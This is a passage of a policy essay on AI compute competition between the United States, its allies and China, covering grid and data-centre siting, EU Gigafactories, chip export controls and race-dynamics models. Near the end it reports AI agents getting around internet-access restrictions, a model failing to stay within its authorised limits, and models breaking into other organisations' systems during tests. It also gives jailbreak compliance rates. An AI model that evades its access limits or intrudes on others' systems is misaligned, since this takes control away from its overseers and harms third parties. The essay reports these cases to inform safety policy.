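Grid operators can save more time by changing what they require before connecting a new power plant. Most wait for transmission upgrades sized for the busiest hours of the year. The Texan operator connects the plant straight away and orders it to cut its output when the lines are full. This is how it has connected projects faster than other American grids. Data centres can also cut back when the grid is busy. The International Energy Agency estimates that if they cut their demand on the grid 1% of the time, or about 88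 hours a year, the United States and the European Union (EU) could accommodate some 110 gigawatts of new ones. AI data centres worldwide will probably use about that much power in 2030. Cloud companies can't switch off their customers for an afternoon, so they would need batteries or a way to move work to quieter hours and other regions.

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection usually burn gas on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose quick permits for cleaner sources instead, as long as they serve as a bridge until the connection is ready. Google is building a group of data centres in Minnesota alongside 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery storage.

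All this adds to a country's compute only if sites and power are scarcer than chips, and the evidence on that is mixed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that power is his company's biggest problem. But in November 2026 Nvidia said its backlog of orders for its newest chips was so large that losing some foreign customers would not reduce its revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If chips are scarcer, a site that opens early in Ohio mostly gets chips that would otherwise have gone to Ireland or Abu Dhabi. Faster building would then change which friendly country has the compute but add little to the total.

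### What residents could lose

Unlike queue fees and flexible demand, a fast-track review might reduce protection for people who live near a data centre. It protects them as well as a slow review if it saves time by letting agencies work in parallel, as officials did for Amazon and Anthropic's site in Indiana, where construction went ahead during air-quality permitting. But it protects them less if inspectors have less time to study the plans or residents have less time to object. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that shorter reviews might miss environmental risks and that hurried connections might strain old equipment.

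A fast lane can also compensate the wrong people. When a developer pays for a transmission line, electricity customers across the region benefit, and when it commits to paying taxes, the treasury does, but the families next door still have the noise and construction traffic. A government could make local approval or payments to the community one of the criteria. Australia's plan goes some way towards this by asking data centres to share benefits with local communities.

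On-site power has produced the sharpest disputes. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide, and one gas plant that Google is building for a data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide a year than San Francisco. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights organisation NAACP, notified xAI that it intended to sue over the turbines at xAI's Memphis site. It argued that xAI had installed them without the permits that federal law requires, near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. That December more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions.

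Solar power would remove the exhaust, but it needs a lot of land. A solar farm takes roughly five to ten acres per megawatt and produces about a quarter of its capacity on average. Running a 100-megawatt data centre on solar alone would take about 2,000 to 4,000 acres, or three to six square miles. One developer of such projects told the Carnegie researchers that permitting was its main bottleneck. Quick permits for clean on-site power would improve the air but give rural residents less say over a large area.

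Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose a moratorium because they think it would give authoritarian competitors the lead. But they warn that lawsuits and local opposition can delay projects for years, so a government that overrides residents may not build faster for long. The Texas pause, which came partly in response to local objections, supports this warning.

### Pooling among allies

The Carnegie proposal is for a "compute coalition", a network of democracies that would build, supply and govern AI infrastructure together without forming a formal organisation or agreeing on every question of AI policy. It answers the third premise by giving developers more places to build, and the sixth by spreading the burden so that no single country has to override its residents to keep up.

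| Member | What it would bring |
|---|---|
| United States | AI companies, chip design, the deepest capital markets |
| Taiwan, South Korea | Factories for advanced chips |
| Netherlands, Japan | Machines for making chips |
| Canada | Hydroelectric power, minerals, AI research |
| Nordic countries | Cool climate, wind and hydroelectric power, Norway's sovereign wealth fund |
| Australia | Solar power, minerals |
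| Germany | Manufacturing expertise |
| India | A large and fast-growing electricity supply |

Pooling existing chips would achieve little. The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, so adding all of it to the American stock would only lower the share needed to match China from 19% to about 18%. The coalition's value lies in what its members could build later, and electricity is the clearest example. The United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 9,500 in China. Adding its main allies closes much of the gap, and adding India puts the coalition well ahead. However, homes and factories already use most of that electricity, so the total is a poor guide to how quickly the members could power new data centres.

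Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that members screen one another's investments more quickly, recognise one another's safety tests, and invest jointly in critical minerals, whose processing China dominates. Members could also get easier access to advanced chips. The model for this is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers based partly on their security ties with Washington. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026. Its own initiative, Pax Silica, aims to secure the AI supply chain, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear that it may rely mainly on the Gulf for data centres.

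Gulf governments can approve a site quickly and have money to invest in it. They also have close ties to China and an interest in using AI to watch and control their populations. A host country gains leverage over everyone who depends on its data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this leverage to the power of oil exporters, and think that hosting even a single-digit percentage of world compute could let a country do real harm if it credibly threatened to switch it off. Democracies that moved a large part of their compute to the Gulf to stay ahead of one autocracy would be giving this leverage to other autocracies.

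Depending on one dominant ally carries a similar risk. A country can't stockpile AI services, and an American provider might cut them off because of sanctions, a change of company policy or a shortage of chips. For example, Washington's export rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if their suppliers file reports. A Brazilian cloud company thus needs American permission for chips that an American competitor in São Paulo can import without a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorized" status open to those in closer allies, which will disrupt their business unless they already have individual approval.

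Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the allies' worries understandable but consider American technology indispensable. That is true of chips today, but the United States also depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, so the allies have something to bargain with if they can act together.

### The delayed European Gigafactories

The EU's programme of AI "Gigafactories" is a test of whether democracies can build compute jointly. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced it in February 2025. Under the plan, the EU, national governments and private investors would fund data centres of around 100,000 AI chips each. By June the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, when it had expected four or five. That month, the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which was running about 100,000 of them by December.

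The Commission once planned to select the winners by the end of 2025, but it didn't open bidding for up to seven sites until 30 July 2026. Bids were due on 12 November, but ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that the organisers moved the deadline to 3 December for the largest sites and to February 2027 for medium-sized ones. They then gave bidders for the largest sites until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission now hopes to start building in 2027.

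Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay to the AI gigafactories "very regrettable" and said the member states had asked for it. DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* quotes her as explaining that governments must arrange their budgets and parliaments must vote on them. According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace complained that another unexpected postponement looked unprofessional and that Europe needed investment rather than more paperwork.

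The funding is also modest and partly uncertain. The whole programme should attract about €30 billion, less than a twentieth of what the four largest American spenders plan for 2026 alone. Of the €5 billion promised from the EU budget, only €1 billion is available so far, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that member states have not yet agreed. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports further doubts from people in the industry, who say that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The rules also require an equal split between training and inference, although inference makes up about 70% of demand.

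National parliaments' control of public spending is a safeguard, but it causes part of the delay, because a programme that needs several parliaments to agree will be slow. The doubts about demand, however, would make any investor hesitate under any form of government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the Gigafactories to be much slower than commercial projects, which would make them a poor use of capital even if the parliaments approved the funding immediately.

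The Gigafactories are therefore evidence against joint public budgets more than against cooperation. Democracies have acted together faster when each only had to change its own rules. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States on restricting sales of advanced chipmaking machines, and both had new export rules in force by September. Most of the Carnegie proposals, such as faster investment screening, resemble those export rules more than they resemble the Gigafactories.

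### What export controls cover

Building and pooling compute increase the stock held by democracies, whereas export controls slow the growth of China's. Export controls bear on the third premise and also on the fifth, since a follower with fewer chips can make less use of what leaks from the leader. They don't require American companies to merge or hand their chips to the government.

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send China its most capable AI chips, the servers that contain them, and much of the equipment for making such chips. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory must therefore presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is meant for a data centre and needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company.

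Until November 2026, the controls left a large gap because they covered goods but not services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the owner ships nothing to the user. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rule didn't expressly cover rented compute (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies.

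According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If a quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's central estimate is rented abroad, losing that access would leave China with 2.1 million. It would then have to give one project 83% of its chips, instead of 62%, to match what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

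That loss would fall mainly on Chinese companies, since Beijing could never direct the rented chips to a central project. Companies that lose access to those chips would probably buy more Chinese ones and install them at home, where the government can direct them. Closing the gap would therefore shrink China's total compute but may raise the share that the state controls.

### The rule on remote access

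BIS published the new rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, which is enough for many research experiments but less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI uses.

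The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Johor starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese customer, it needs American permission, even if it bought the chips for something else. Exporters must check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Much of the rented compute may therefore still be running at the end of 2026.

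A company could in principle get around the rule by renting slightly less than the limit at many unconnected sites, because the limit applies to each data centre or to several that share work as a unit. The rule also exempts computing that only runs recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social network. A Chinese company might rent a large cluster under this exemption and use it for something else. An inspector would find this hard to detect from outside.

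The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS claims authority under a 2018 law, but it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it doubted whether existing law was enough. That bill has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, although data centres had operated openly for years without being told so.

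Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS used an emergency procedure that let it act without first asking for public comments. Export controls don't affect residents' rights or safety testing, but here the government weakened one safeguard, legal review. The damage is limited because companies can still comment until January and can challenge the rule in court.

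### The H200 sales

While the United States was closing the gap in remote access, it also allowed some direct sales. In January 2026 BIS began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the previous generation. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, independent testers in the United States had to examine the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

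Officials approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. At the end of 2026, American policy still allowed the sales, but Nvidia had not resumed them.

Beijing had already blocked most of the H200s. About 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly two-thirds of the compute that Huawei was due to make in 2026, and a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total stock. Several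 large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

### Whether the controls bind

Chinese executives provide the most direct evidence that the controls work. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's move to its own chips. Leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. RAND reports similar complaints from ByteDance and Baidu, and says companies have to ration compute, which limits how many models they can train at once and how large those models can be.

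These executives have an interest in the matter because they want to buy the chips, but their actions support what they say. Companies have paid smugglers, stockpiled chips and built data centres as far away as Mexico, which would be a waste of money if Chinese chips were nearly as good. Chinese officials and state media more often call the controls futile, which Anthropic suspects is an attempt to influence American policy.

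The compute gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Huawei produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but it might have been far behind even without controls on chipmaking machines. China also would not have bought enough American chips to close the gap if it had been free to, because its AI companies earn much less than OpenAI and Anthropic. The controls probably explain a good part of the gap, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong suggest that the Chinese government's choices now explain some of it too.

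### The case against the controls

Critics mainly worry that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which then earns the money and experience it needs to improve. RAND expects the controls to limit Chinese developers but also to strengthen parts of the Chinese chip industry. In ChinAI, Ding adds that supply chains may be changing in ways that would make future controls ineffective. Nvidia used a version of this argument to win permission for the H200 sales.

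Anthropic replies that China's main programmes for its chip industry predate the controls, and that China has made little progress on the hardest steps despite enormous spending. Beijing kept favouring Chinese chips when Washington offered the American H200, which supports the first point. Critics can answer that Chinese leaders learned from the controls not to depend on a supplier that might be cut off again. Even if they are right, selling chips now would not undo that lesson, so their argument is a stronger case against imposing the controls in 2022 than for lifting them today.

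The case for controls also depends on when AI becomes decisive. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the benefits of the controls shrink and their side effects matter more. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the AI transition comes while China is still short of chips, G the benefit of the controls in that case, and L the harm they do if it comes later, when China has a stronger chip industry because of them. The controls are worth having if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

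p > L / (G + L).

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the controls make sense only if an early transition is more likely than not. If the harm would be a third as large, a probability above 25% is enough. L includes only the part of China's progress that the controls cause, which is probably well below the total because Beijing would pursue its own chips anyway. The controls can therefore make sense even if an early transition is less likely than a late one.

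Controls also make it harder to cooperate on safety. Ding supports talks with China on AI risks and thinks tighter chip controls will undermine them, especially if governments ever want to use the chips themselves to check compliance with an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile, but wants their supporters to admit this drawback. The November rule caused immediate friction. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, and the rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

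Anthropic takes the opposite view, that China will be more willing to engage on safety when the United States has a large lead. A country that is losing a race has more reason to want the race limited, but it also has reason to suspect that the limits would keep it behind. A Chinese government that has just lost access to a quarter of its companies' compute may see any American safety proposal as another export control.

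## Safety under competition, and agreements to limit the pace

A democracy can lose a safeguard without any government deciding to remove it. A developer that fears a rival will release a model first may cut safety testing from two months to two weeks, even if the law doesn't change. Premise 6 might then hold for safety testing even in a country that keeps its courts, planning rules and independent companies. A lead large enough to allow time for caution might prevent this, as might an agreement that removes the pressure to hurry.

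### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

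A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, whereas letting the leader win would be worth half of 0.8, or 0.4. It would therefore overtake. The leader has to lower its safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.6. The follower would then have to go down to 0.3 to win, and 0.3 is also what it gets by letting the leader win. In general,

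leader's safety = lead / e,

up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The following risks of disaster are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ set to 1.

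| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, and extra teams increase it. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. A team that knows neither can only weigh a small extra chance of winning against a small extra chance of disaster.

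Adding teams can also reduce the risk, but only when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this situation, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a race with one round, one winner and no regulator, in which every precaution slows a team down. In practice, testing often makes a product better, and a company can lose customers through an accident that falls far short of a disaster. The model's explanation of the risk still applies to real races, where all the teams may understand the danger perfectly and still cut their precautions.

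### Whether a wide lead makes the leader careful

Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think that a tighter race would tempt democracies to cut corners and that a clear lead would reduce the pressure. They want democracies to gain relative to China but don't think the world as a whole needs to build faster. The formula above supports both, since the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead.

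Jeff Ding is not convinced that a large American lead makes outcomes safer. In ChinAI he quotes Armstrong and colleagues' result that extra teams can reduce the danger, but that result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. A better argument for his view is that safety in their formula depends on the lead divided by enmity, and some ways of widening a lead, such as export controls, may make the rival more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 50% to 38%.

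A wide lead may also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice helped them catch up. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because people playing a game risk much less than a company or a government does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower's recklessness does no harm unless the follower wins, but a real company can cause harm from second place by building a dangerous model and publishing its weights.

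The lead that matters to a company is its lead over its closest competitor, which for OpenAI is probably Anthropic or Google. America's lead over China could double without giving OpenAI more time for testing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Keeping several independent developers protects a democracy against a seizure of power, but may therefore reduce safety.

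A government can reduce that disadvantage by requiring every developer to run the same tests, so that none falls behind by being careful. The US government can require this of American companies but not Chinese ones, and a national lead would help it accept the delay. The safety case for a wide lead therefore depends on the government using the lead to allow time for testing.

### Pressure and pauses in 2026

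In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

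President Trump has resisted regulation for a similar reason, although the United States was ahead of China. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

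Developers nevertheless stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

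OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

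The pauses count against the claim that competition prevents developers from stopping, since OpenAI paused while Anthropic and Google were close behind. But both companies that paused had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so they were reacting to harm that had already happened. A pause of a few weeks also gives up only a small part of a lead of months over Chinese rivals. A harder test would be whether a developer would stop for half a year because of harm that its researchers had only predicted.

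### How careful Chinese developers are

Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of the thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests by the American testing centre CAISI, which used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also refused dangerous requests of this kind far less often than leading American models.

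The difference is large, though Anthropic competes with these companies and CAISI belongs to a rival government. But the tests measure protection against misuse, and a model that refuses every malicious request may still escape its developer's control. The companies may also run evaluations they don't publish. Some of the gap may exist because these companies are behind, since a company that is short of chips and trying to catch up has reasons to do less safety work under any government.

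When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards, as Anthropic points out. But outsiders can also test the model as thoroughly as they like, without the developer's permission.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that autocracies carry a higher risk of catastrophe because officials suppress dissent and are reluctant to report bad news. Their examples are Chernobyl and the destruction of the Aral Sea. They also quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who expects authoritarian regimes to make more unsafe decisions about powerful AI. Chernobyl fits the argument well. Soviet designers knew of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's control rods, but the operators didn't understand it. Two days after the explosion in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government had announced the accident.

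Democracies also hide accidents, especially in secret programmes. In October 1957 a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the government released it some thirty years later. The comparison suggests that a secret national AI project would be dangerous in either kind of regime. Democracies have an advantage because journalists, courts and opposition politicians can uncover failures, but they lose much of it when they classify the work.

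A ruling party that wants to control everything has its own reason to fear an AI system it cannot control. So while the evidence on Chinese practice shows a gap in precautions today, it doesn't establish that China would refuse to take them if its leaders came to see the danger as serious.

### Whether racing defeats itself

In the worked example, with e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, both teams would gain from a binding agreement to take full precautions. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. With e at 1, only the leader would gain, because the follower considers a safe victory for its rival as bad as a disaster and so has no reason to help the leader be careful.

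Such enemies could still agree before they knew who would lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to calculate a team's average payoff over winning and losing. With two teams, e at 1 and public information, that payoff is 0.17 without an agreement and 0.5 with full precautions, so even the most hostile rivals would roughly triple their expected payoff by agreeing. An agreement may therefore become harder to reach as one country's lead widens, which weakens Anthropic's view that a large American lead gives the best prospects for talks.

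Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a broader case for cooperation. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, usually believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief also makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects permanent defeat may go to war to prevent it, and developers in a hurry may lose control of what they build. Even if the United States won, whoever controlled the system there would have enough power to undermine democracy.

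They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Suppose the payoffs to one country are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

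If the rival holds back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because victory was safe as well as decisive, racing would be better for every value of p.

Whether the dilemma is one of trust therefore depends on how dangerous governments think winning is. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result in a 2026 model of two firms, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, in which low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A government that believes its own developers can keep superintelligence under control will not see the race as a trap.

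Fear of the other regime also makes restraint harder. If Washington thought that holding back alone would mean permanent domination by Beijing, it might value that outcome at −5 instead of 0. It would then need to be 86% sure that China was holding back before doing so itself, up from 50%. Beijing might make the same calculation about Washington. Few governments would be that confident in a rival's restraint without a way to verify it.

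Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other's capabilities, but in their model teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other's restraint. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. Not knowing rivals' capabilities may be safer in a race without agreements, but an agreement requires openness about them.

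### What inspectors could count

The properties that let a government control compute at home would also help foreign inspectors.

| What an agreement might limit | How to check it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory output, sales records, counts on site | Keep smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
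| Large training runs | Records made by the chips | Use undeclared chips or falsify the purpose of a run |
| Research methods | Interviews, whistleblowers | Run small experiments that look like ordinary work |

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how chips could provide evidence about training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check that the recorded run produced those weights. They would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could assemble a large untracked stock.

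Inspectors could examine a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. If 1% of the declared chips had been used in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Sampling declared chips would not detect undeclared ones, however, so an agreement would first need a reliable count of all chips.

There is currently no such count for China. ChinaTalk's high and low estimates of Chinese compute differ by 3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Smugglers have reason to hide the chips they bring in, and Huawei's growing output doesn't appear in any American supplier's sales records. Washington would also have to trust recording software on Chinese chips, and Beijing would have to trust it on Nvidia's.

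A small hidden cluster would be of limited use for training. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical maximum speed could repeat GPT-4's training run in about two months. It would draw about 12.5 megawatts, little enough to pass as an ordinary data centre. But a run a hundred times larger would take the same chips 16 years. To train a frontier model in secret, a government would need many such sites linked over long distances, and each extra site would increase the chance of discovery.

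Research would be easier to hide. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and a project could run automated researchers on chips that officially served customers. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run of the permitted size could do after two years what would take nine times as much compute today. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or add limits on what models can do.

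Autocracies would find it easier to cheat on an agreement because they have no free press, and whistleblowers there face greater danger. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and watch the gates of a missile factory, and both countries destroyed the missiles the treaty covered. An agreement on AI would need similar inspections, at least for the largest sites.

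### Pledges and proposals to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

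Evaluators inside a company may discover that it is cutting corners, but they don't slow anyone down. An agreement among competitors to delay their products would, but it may break antitrust law unless the government permits it, and it wouldn't slow developers in China. Amodei's later steps therefore depend on governments, and the US government has so far been unwilling.

Even so, pressure for a slowdown is growing. Amodei and Altman both published further calls for caution on 30 November. VOA quotes the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Voters might therefore lead a democracy to restrain its developers, whatever its rivals do.

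Several prominent Chinese advisers rejected the companies' calls at a forum in Hong Kong that week. The Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, from DonanımHaber, quotes Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory as saying that development matters above all. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, objected that powerful people with their own interests should not set the pace. He would treat AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting.

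These advisers acknowledge the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to improve itself, and the group favoured working with the United States on safety. An agreement on standards and incident reports therefore looks more achievable than one on speed. It wouldn't remove the need to match a rival's compute, but if both countries required the same tests, neither would fall behind by testing.

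### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised another meeting by November after Trump and Xi met later that month. The leaders also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

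The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other without anyone ordering it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Joe Biden and Xi had reached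 a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese-language opinion piece, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December it was still unclear what the round had produced.

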